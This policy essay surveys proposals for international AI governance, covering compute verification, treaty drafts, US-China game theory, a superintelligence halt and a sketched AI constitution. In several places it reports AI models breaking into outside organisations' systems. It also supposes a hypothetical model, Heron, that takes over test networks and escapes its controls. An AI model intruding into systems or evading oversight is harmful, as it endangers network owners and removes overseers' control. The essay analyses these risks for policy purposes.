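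Judging by the pilots, oversight is the most practical of the three today, because people can count chips, read logs and question staff without new hardware. Infrastructure comes next, with equipment that works on single racks but needs a few more years of development. Cryptographic proof of a complete training run is furthest off. The Oxford report finds that many possible agreements look verifiable without speculative technology, although some would need major investment.

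The closest nuclear precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites as a case of rivals working together. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two sides compared their ways of estimating the size of a blast. In 1990, after agreeing on the checks, they ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974.

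An AI version could be quite cheap. Each country would bring its own monitoring devices to a data centre in a third country, stocked with older chips and running a published open-weight model so that neither side risked its secrets. One team would run a mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs, the other would try to tell them apart, and then they would swap roles. Both governments would learn how often the devices missed a forbidden job and how often they raised a false alarm. The inspection calculation above uses assumed values for both rates. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts, which would be a natural place to plan the test.

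Other precedents are weaker than they look. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out treaty-based inspections in China alongside two Chinese agencies. This shows that foreign inspectors can work there, but China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and the agency inspects only civilian facilities that China has volunteered. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals that deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive checks at military sites, but China never joined those treaties. Experiments cannot settle whether either government would admit inspectors to its leading AI laboratories, because that depends on political will.

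### Is the window closing?

*The Closing Window* argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait, because the chips, methods and models they would need to control keep spreading. Its author, Peter Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The paper lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. It rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Those last five are continued progress in training methods, new kinds of AI that need less computation, and the creation, release or independent spread of catastrophically dangerous models.

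The detection figures give the argument some support. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, so that a secret site would need 10,000 chips for about ten months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the slow end of the range mentioned earlier, the same job would take 3,300 chips next year and 1,100 the year after. The site would then draw about one megawatt, and its power use would look like a hotel's. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, the fast end of the range, the site would need fewer than 200 chips after one year. Nobody knows how much computation a catastrophically dangerous model would take.

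Distributed training could let a developer split one run among many small clusters joined over the internet, each below the size that inspectors look for. Companies are publishing research on how to do this efficiently. The paper suggests lowering the size at which monitoring starts. It also suggests asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, but acknowledges that competent adversaries might evade this.

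Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion from a technical analysis, though not entirely independently, because both papers build on the same draft treaty. Their analysis also shows that finding chips already sold is getting steadily harder. Tracking new chips stays feasible as long as only a few factories make them, and covert factories can't currently produce frontier AI chips. Monitoring declared sites also remains possible, although it costs more as the number of sites grows.

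Inspectors will probably have better tools in three years than they have now, and a serious accident could make governments more willing to use them. The paper classifies a refusal to accept verification as reversible. But better tools would not allow a published model to be recalled or make a scattered stock of unrecorded chips easy to find. Waiting for better tools is reasonable only if governments keep track of the hardware in the meantime.

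The argument applies much less to modest agreements. A country that only wants comparable test results and prompt warnings doesn't need to find every chip, and the paper itself says its measures matter less to governments that accept lower assurance. Its claim that the recommendations would have relatively small downsides today is also a little optimistic. One recommendation is to limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. This would keep chips in a few visible places, but it would increase the dependence that alarmed American allies after the June 2026 shutdown.

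Two other recommendations are easier to accept. Governments could record each new AI chip as it leaves the factory, and the United States and China could tell each other where their major AI data centres are. Neither commits anyone to pausing development, and both would be much easier now than after another few million chips have changed hands without a record.

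## What treaties and international bodies have been proposed?

Researchers and former officials have proposed international bodies for four jobs: assessing what AI can do, setting standards and auditing compliance, restricting development, and building advanced AI jointly. The two most detailed drafts would ban large training runs before they start. Most of the designs would help much less once a company has finished a dangerous model, which is the problem governments faced in 2026.

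### Four bodies from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out most of the options early. Some of its eleven co-authors worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper listed eight functions that governments might perform together and grouped them into four possible bodies. It compared each body with existing organisations, whose rules give some idea of who might vote and pay.

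| Proposed body | Main job | Existing models | How one of these votes and raises money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Governments approve summaries by consensus and contribute voluntarily |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's civil aviation agency, the Financial Action Task Force | The IAEA's 35-country board usually decides by majority, and members pay fixed shares |
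| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Governments, foundations and vaccine makers sit on Gavi's board, and donors fund it |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing power together to work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Each member state has one vote and pays according to its national income |

Restricting AI would not be the main job of any of the four bodies. The paper mentions controlling chips, models and other inputs as a possible function, but warns of significant trade-offs because the technology has many ordinary uses.

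Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their proposals. Politics could distort the commission's findings, and standards could fall behind the technology. A body that spreads access to AI might also spread dangerous abilities. The safety project might not get access to the best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build those models.

Three years later, governments have largely created the commission through the two scientific panels. The Network does some of a standards body's technical work but has no authority to audit anyone.

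### Standards with consequences

A standard has little force unless failing to meet it costs something. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, can't fine a country, but banks elsewhere become wary of any country on its blacklist. Belfield would use access to advanced AI chips in a similar way. The plan has four institutions:

1. National regulators would add security rules and reports on data-centre use to the notices and risk assessments described earlier. Eventually, developers might need permission to release a model.
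2. An International AI Agency would monitor these national rules and help countries share in AI's benefits. It would grow out of the Network and try out data-centre inspections only at a late stage.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would give each advanced chip a unique identity and an entry in a registry, with random audits of who holds it. Countries without certified rules could not import the chips.
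4. The United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint project.

The import ban would be a serious penalty for a country that buys its chips abroad. It would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, or on China, to the extent that China can make its own. Developers in those two countries build the strongest models. A certified regulator could also still let a dangerous model through, because the agency would certify only the country's rules.

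A looser option is the Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed in 2024 at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Governments would first agree on broad aims, such as sharing AI's benefits and reducing its global risks, and then negotiate detailed protocols. Such conventions usually have a conference of all members, a small member-funded secretariat, and few penalties. Any firm limits are set in the protocols, which bind only the countries that join them.

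Starting with a framework convention and adding binding limits later can work quickly or very slowly. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and a protocol with binding limits two years later. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005. To bring in many countries early, an AI convention would probably start with a text that doesn't restrain developers.

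GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* favours an even lighter arrangement, the Strategic Foresight Group's proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Its members would agree on minimum safeguards, definitions of extreme risks and ways to respond together. The definitions alone would be useful, but the joint response would be the hardest part to negotiate because members would have to decide who votes and who acts.

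### Do rivals gain more by racing?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, proposes constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI that others can verify, report and independently audit. Auditors can more easily confirm that a company followed a required step than that its model is safe. But a company could follow every step and still produce a dangerous model, so the two governments would also need to agree on how to respond if that happens.

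The claim about rational choice matters to every design here, because no treaty will last if each side does better by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They describe the race as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Invented values for country A show the difference, with higher numbers for better outcomes:

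| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing. Holding back is better if p is above one half. This is a trust dilemma, in which A wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that B will. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A can then expect 1 + 4p from racing, which is always more than 4p, so A races whatever it believes about B.

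Katzke and Futerman think racing is extremely dangerous even for the leading country, because it raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI system. A government that expects to stay in control and gain a lasting military advantage would value a solo lead more highly. We can't determine mathematically which view is right.

Penalties can change this result. If sanctions reduced the value of racing alone to 2, A would need only a one-in-three chance that B would hold back for it to be worthwhile for A to do the same. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes a similar case for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other.

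Sceptics doubt that governments would keep to agreed limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but warns that binding agreements can weaken the side that honours them and help the side that doesn't, which is the case where A gets zero in the table. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes China's intentions as revisionist and criticises recent US strategy for neglecting Beijing's political goals. A government that shares this view will put p close to zero, and only strong verification is likely to change its mind.

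### A halt to superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further. They want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they say could take decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The council could add other powerful states, and the coalition would try to bring in nearly every country. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. A council this small could change the rules quickly, but neither founder could outvote the other, so it could hardly act against either. Coalition members outside the council would be bound by rules they could not vote on.

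The central rule limits the computation used in training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ban would start well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the maximum computation permitted for training. People could keep using existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster could not break the ban quickly, because 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about 18 days to complete 10²² operations and five years to complete 10²⁴.

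The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Otherwise, if training methods improved threefold each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the computing limit after about 15 months. A single discovery can bring even larger gains. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs and would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. Developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

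Members would first control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. If anyone tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use diplomacy and economic sanctions, then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. In practice, that could mean sabotage or military force.

The co-authors accept that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They think having no agreement would be worse, because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and no government would accept that level of risk from a nuclear plant. They want both the United States and China in the agreement because an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without enforcement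 in other countries might last a couple of years.

### Objections to the halt

The most obvious objection is that governments won't agree to it. The co-authors concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree in mid-2025, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, is more hopeful, arguing that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban because no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. But governments can share that interest and still disagree about whether the technology is near. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. China might see a freeze as such a deal, while the United States might object to losing its lead.

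Some campaigners have instead proposed a conditional treaty, under which members would halt risky training only once their AI institutes judged that loss of control was close. According to TIME, many people find a full pause politically unpalatable, partly because human-level AI may still be a long way off. A conditional treaty would be easier to sign, but it depends on the institutes recognising the danger in time, and their tests for loss of control are among their least reliable.

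Another objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, because it would gather AI chips in a few places and have officials monitor training runs and track researchers. The co-authors reply that the present course could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has similarly warned that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Doing nothing is therefore also dangerous, but that doesn't make the monitoring safe. An agreement would still need courts or independent reviewers to stop a government from using researcher interviews to find dissidents.

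Some critics think the plan is too permissive, because the chips would still exist. A country that withdrew could immediately use its chips for a forbidden training run, and sanctions might come too late to stop it. If members had dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. The plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on verification and political will to deter a breakout.

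The agreement's reliance on controlling training has also become a more serious problem since it was written. Its co-authors want it in force before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could automate much of AI research. After that, they say, governments would need more invasive controls on use. Recent progress in hacking and automated research doesn't prove that anyone has built such a model, but an agreement signed now would need rules for running models as well as training them. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the agreement leaves unmonitored, could run Heron.

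### A separate draft with 15 council seats

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same general limit on training but a different governing structure. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency. A conference of all members, with one vote each, would set policy and adopt the budget. Each member's share of the budget would be based on the UN's scale of contributions, with a minimum and a maximum.

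An Executive Council of 15 would appoint the agency's director-general and approve surprise inspections. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. No member would have a veto. If all 15 voted, eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre, even if both countries objected. This would be fairer to the rest of the world than a council of two, but it would also give the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, a strong reason to stay out.

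Under the draft, the director-general could lower a computing threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. To keep the change, the council would seek consensus for 24 hours and, if that failed, take a majority vote. Developers would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and could begin if the agency didn't answer within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period any number of times. The agency could also pause a run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. Countries outside the treaty would have no access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence.

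The draft's definition of superintelligence, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, is harder to apply because no institute could safely test whether a system meets it. The draft therefore assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build one. That makes the rule enforceable, but it would treat a careless university and a secret state project as having the same aim.

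### Building advanced AI together

Governments could also try to replace the race with a shared project. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot between the United States and its allies, which would expand as it succeeded, absorb the remaining private projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a leading training run might require five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Governments might have to share a cost that large anyway, and Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state.

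The members would have to decide whether to tie votes to funding. Under CERN's rule of one vote per country, the United States could provide most of the money and still be outvoted on whether to release the model. If votes were proportional to funding, the smaller members would be paying for a project the United States controls. China might see little difference between an allied project and an American one, and could speed up its own work in response.

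In 1946, an American proposal for an international Atomic Development Authority met this kind of suspicion. Ho and colleagues cite the proposal as a precedent for a body that holds dangerous technology. The Authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities worldwide, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

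Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared an international monopoly on advanced AI with a non-proliferation regime and one based on verification. They concluded that it was too early to say which was most feasible, but that some policies would be useful under all three. A registry of advanced chips seems to be one such policy, since enforcing any of the three regimes would require knowing where the chips are.

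### Are nuclear and chemical weapons good models?

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed dangers ranging from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that called for an international AI safety body in 2023. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, written after the Seoul summit, she objected that countries' commitments were still voluntary. Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018. In a statement for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, he said that preventing serious and possibly irreversible damage from AI was in "our vital common interest".

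The record of earlier weapons treaties gives these proposals a good deal of support. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193. In 2023, the convention's inspection body, the OPCW, confirmed that countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. The convention is particularly relevant to AI because its inspectors visit commercial plants that make ordinary products. It also bans any toxic chemical made or kept for a prohibited purpose, including newly invented ones that aren't on its lists. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit supplying a capability for certain purposes, without naming each model.

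Arms control treaties have also failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the chemical convention in 2013, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. Iran's secret nuclear sites were exposed in August 2002, but the UN first imposed sanctions more than four years later, in December 2006. If governments responded as slowly to a dangerous AI model, other developers would have caught up long before they acted.

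AI models also differ from fissile material and chemicals in ways that make control harder:

| | Fissile material | Toxic chemicals | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Takes reactors or enrichment plants | Takes ingredients and equipment | Anyone with the weights can copy the files |
| Dangerous amount | Roughly stable; inspectors use 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a guide | Roughly stable for each chemical | The computation needed falls every year |
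| Detection | Radiation and physical samples | Chemical traces | A copied file may leave no physical trace |
| Disposal | Dilution or guarded storage | Destruction while inspectors watch | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

AI chips resemble fissile material more closely than AI models do. Belfield notes that each item on one list of sensitive nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. In at least this respect, new chips are easier to track than nuclear equipment. But a country will want millions of AI chips for ordinary work, whereas it can give up weapons-grade uranium and still run its hospitals.

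The nuclear agreements could also build on an existing institution. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it much of its present inspection work, took effect in 1970. An AI treaty would have to create its inspectorate at the same time as its rules, or rely at first on national institutes.

### What happens when a model crosses the limit?

Suppose governments have agreed on the hacking limit proposed earlier, and an institute in country A tests Heron just after its developer finishes training. The model takes control of 20 of the 40 test networks, above the limit of 13.

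The closest real case, the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was much less structured. According to the War on the Rocks article *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the company's jailbreak finding to the US Treasury secretary, and the shutdown order followed within about 24 hours. It is unclear whether any third party had validated the finding.

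Each design would handle Heron differently:

| Design | Who learns of the result | Who decides | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission | Its experts, after publication | Nobody | Nothing |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | A's regulator, then the agency if A reports it | A on the model; the agency on A's certificate | A can block release; other countries can stop selling chips to A |
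| Framework convention | Whoever a protocol names | A, unless a protocol provides otherwise | Only what A has accepted |
| Martin and Kelly's audited constraints | Auditors and those who receive their reports | Most likely each government, for its own companies | The other government can end its own restraint |
| US-China superintelligence agreement | Coalition inspectors, if they monitored the run | The United States and China | Limits on training, then sanctions or disruption |
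| 15-seat agency | Agency staff, if they monitored the run | The agency, under its council | A pause in training; loss of access to chips |
| Joint project | The project's own staff | Member governments | They hold the weights and can withhold the model |

The two bans would often apply to Heron too early or too late. If its training exceeded 10²⁴ operations after the training ban took effect, the developer would have broken the rules before anyone tested the model. If the developer trained it earlier, the training ban would not stop people from using it. The test result would matter most in a monitored run below the limit, where the 15-seat agency could order a pause. But the agency would keep information about declared runs secret unless it found a violation, so Country B's hospitals, which would be among Heron's most likely targets, might hear nothing about it while it remained within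 the training limit.

Belfield's agency could act on a finished model through country A's own regulator. But cutting off a country's chip imports over one model is so drastic that members might never do it. The joint project would have the firmest control over its own model but no control over a rival in country C.

A standards body could fill much of this gap if it could warn every member's cyber security agency within a day and order the kind of 30-day hold proposed earlier. The hold could use the voting rule for surprise inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspection requested by one country goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote against it within 12 hours. On a council of 15, it would take 12 votes to stop the hold, so A and a few allies could not block it. A's government could still refuse to carry out the order, but by then the other members would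 know what Heron can do and could start protecting their networks.

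## Could such a framework serve as a constitution for AI?

A framework for testing models, sharing findings and controlling access could serve as a constitution if governments wrote down who may decide what, and how others can challenge those decisions. No government or organisation seems to have published a full text of that kind. A good one would probably be short, with long-lasting provisions for the offices, their limits and the right of appeal, and would leave test scores and access lists to rules that expire.

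### Three meanings of the word

AI companies use "constitution" for a document that guides a model's behaviour. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* names Anthropic's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec as sets of principles that the companies train their models to follow. Such a document can include an instruction for Claude to refuse to help with a weapon, but it doesn't give a British institute the right to test Claude, and the company can rewrite it. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes limiting the companies' choice by having a randomly selected council of citizens choose a small set of model constitutions. A company would have to adopt one of them to get US federal contracts.

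Politicians have also used "constitution" to mean a pledge by companies, as President Trump did in September 2026. An intergovernmental constitution would instead be a founding agreement between states that creates offices for governing AI and sets out their powers and the limits on them.

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, uses "constitution" more loosely. Stanger argues that a few private firms are already writing one by deciding who may use the most powerful systems and on what terms. For example, Anthropic decided in April to offer Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that a single company made the decision without public deliberation or a treaty to guide it. This is a good argument for public rules, though Stanger would prefer that libraries and other civic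 bodies, rather than governments, found the new institutions.

The proposals for agreements between states stop well short of a constitution. The Call for Control asks governments only to explore an institution, and the Manchester Compact so far consists of four principles. The draft treaty with a 15-seat council comes closest because it has a conference, a director-general and voting rules, but its main purpose is to prevent superintelligence. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, its drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

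### What makes an agreement constitutional

An agreement works as a constitution if it creates offices, grants and limits their powers, ranks above the ordinary rules made under it, provides a way to settle disputes, and sets out how members can amend it. Four existing treaties do most of this, though only two have "constitution" in their names.

| Treaty | Main offices | Powers and limits | Rank | Disputes | Amendment |
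|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter (1945) | General Assembly, Security Council, Secretariat, International Court of Justice | The Council can bind all members on peace and security; outside that, the UN may not intervene in domestic affairs | Prevails over members' other treaties | The Court, if the states involved accept its authority | Two-thirds of members, including the Council's five permanent members |
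| Constitution of the International Labour Organization, ILO (1919) | Conference, Governing Body, International Labour Office | The Conference adopts labour conventions, which bind only countries that ratify them | Above the ILO's own rules | International Court of Justice | Two-thirds of Conference votes, then two-thirds of members, including five of the ten leading industrial ones |
| Constitution of the World Health Organization, WHO (1946) | World Health Assembly, Executive Board, Secretariat | The Assembly can make binding regulations on five listed subjects, but a member can opt out | Above the WHO's own regulations | International Court of Justice, if talks fail | Two-thirds of the Assembly, then two-thirds of members |
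| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | Seabed authority, tribunal, commission on continental shelves | The authority controls mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction | Prevails over the sea treaties of 1958 | Compulsory courts or arbitration, with exceptions such as military activities | Formal amendment is slow, so states have added separate agreements |

Tommy Koh of Singapore, who presided over the final stage of the law of the sea negotiations, called the resulting treaty "a constitution for the oceans". It deserves the name mainly because of its disputes procedure, under which one member state can usually take another to a tribunal or to arbitration without needing the other's consent each time.

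The two older constitutions contain provisions that would suit AI. Under the WHO constitution, a new regulation takes effect for every member that doesn't object by a deadline, so the organisation doesn't have to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve it. Governments could adopt common test settings in the same way. The ILO constitution obliges governments to put each new convention before their national lawmakers, normally within a year. It also gives every country four votes at the Conference, two for the government and one each for employers and workers. An AI body could copy this to include people outside government, but it should be wary of giving votes to the few companies it is supposed to restrain.

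### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump met the leaders of six AI companies at the White House, and they all signed a short text on safety. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the text the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

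The meeting followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that people inside OpenAI had warned of safety problems months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. Executives had dismissed the warnings, the newspaper reported. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as saying, "It's almost like a constitution, in a way."

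As Mascellino describes it, the text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
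3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the commitment a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

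Critics focused on who would do the checking. Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the audits go to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

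Stanger had described a similar weakness three weeks earlier. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on what people could post, and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025, Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. A company that creates its own overseer can decide what the overseer may review. It could limit a board committee on AI safety in the same way, though an outside auditor would at least have a professional reputation to lose.

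The Joint Commitment meets almost none of the criteria for a constitution. Its offices are inside each company, except for an auditor who reports to the company's board, and none has authority over another company. It creates no new legal requirements, so it ranks below ordinary law. Nobody announced a way to enforce it or to settle disputes over whether a company had kept its word. Its mention of possible legislation falls well short of an amendment procedure. No foreign government signed it, so country B would have no right to be told if an auditor found that Heron, the imaginary hacking model, had escaped its controls.

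The record of an earlier pledge isn't very encouraging. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out what companies promised the Biden administration that year, including having insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers. Researchers later scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight such promises, and the average was 54 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they didn't describe in public, which outsiders can't give them credit for.

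A bill in Congress offers a firmer version. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the government would license the independent verifiers, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. This would be an ordinary national law, but it would restrain a company more than a pledge that its author compares to a constitution.

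Even so, the Joint Commitment could be useful to other governments. Its signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, none of which signed the Paris Declaration in November. A British or Japanese official can now ask any of the four for its external audit, and a company that refused would need to explain why.

### Articles for an AI constitution

An intergovernmental constitution for AI would need to cover measurement, sharing, access control and the conduct of the people in charge. The numbers in the following sketch are illustrative.

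| Article | What it would provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Joint action on advanced hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control | No power over political speech or ordinary uses of AI |
| 2. Offices | An assembly of all members, an elected council of 15, a technical office and an appeals panel | Nobody may serve in two of them, and none may build or sell models |
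| 3. Measuring | Members require their developers to give two institutes the same version of each frontier model | The institutes may use it only for testing |
| 4. Sharing | Members warn one another within 24 hours of a serious finding and later publish the conclusion | Details go only to named officials until a repair is ready |
| 5. Controlling access | The council can hold back a release for 30 days, or restrict a model for six months if two institutes find it over the threshold | Defenders in every member country can apply for access on equal terms |
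| 6. Emergencies | The head of the technical office can order an immediate hold for 72 hours, which the council can extend to 30 days | No renewal on the same evidence, and no suspension of appeals |
| 7. Appeals | Developers, governments and defenders refused access can appeal | A decision within 14 days, with published reasons |
| 8. Technical rules | Thresholds, test settings and standards for approving users | Each expires after a year unless the council renews it |
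| 9. Public review | A citizens' assembly examines each use of emergency powers | It can't see secrets or overrule the council, which must reply in public |
| 10. Change | Two-thirds of members can amend the text; articles 5 and 6 lapse after five years unless two-thirds renew them | The duties to test and to warn continue |

Members would carry out the council's orders through their own laws. A government that refused could lose its vote and its guaranteed places on other members' access lists. That penalty is mild compared with cutting off a country's chips, so members might be willing to impose it.

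Suppose the technical office learns on a Friday evening that Heron can break into a common type of hospital software, and the developer plans to publish the weights on Saturday. Under article 6, the head of the office could stop publication without waiting for a council meeting. That person would be both accuser and judge, which is tolerable for 72 hours but not for six months. On Monday, the council would have to take over the hold or let it lapse. The developer could tell the appeals panel that the test network was set up wrongly, and the panel's specialists could read the full transcripts in a secure room. A hospital group in Kenya could also appeal if the developer had refused it access to the tool it needed for repairs.

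The UN learned from a sanctions case that people need a way to appeal decisions made against them. In 2001, the Security Council put a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, on a list of people whose assets all members had to freeze. Kadi couldn't see the evidence or challenge it before an independent body. In 2008, the EU's highest court struck down the European measure that applied the freeze to Kadi, partly because it breached his right to be heard. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. An AI body that kept lists of approved and rejected users would face the same complaints, so it should have its appeals panel from the start.

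Governments also need to settle emergency powers before an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, frightened leaders may write the rules in a few days, when they are most likely to grant broad powers without debating when those powers should expire. A draft finished now would be useful then, even if no government is yet willing to sign it.

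### Rules that last and rules that expire

Lasting rules let people plan. In 2026, the United States shut off two models and restored them within three weeks, and a hospital abroad could not know whether that would happen again. A rival government also has more reason to accept limits if the other side's next leader can't cancel them by signing an order. Neither benefit requires permanent thresholds, because hospitals and rival governments mostly need to know who can change a rule, how much notice they will get and where they can object.

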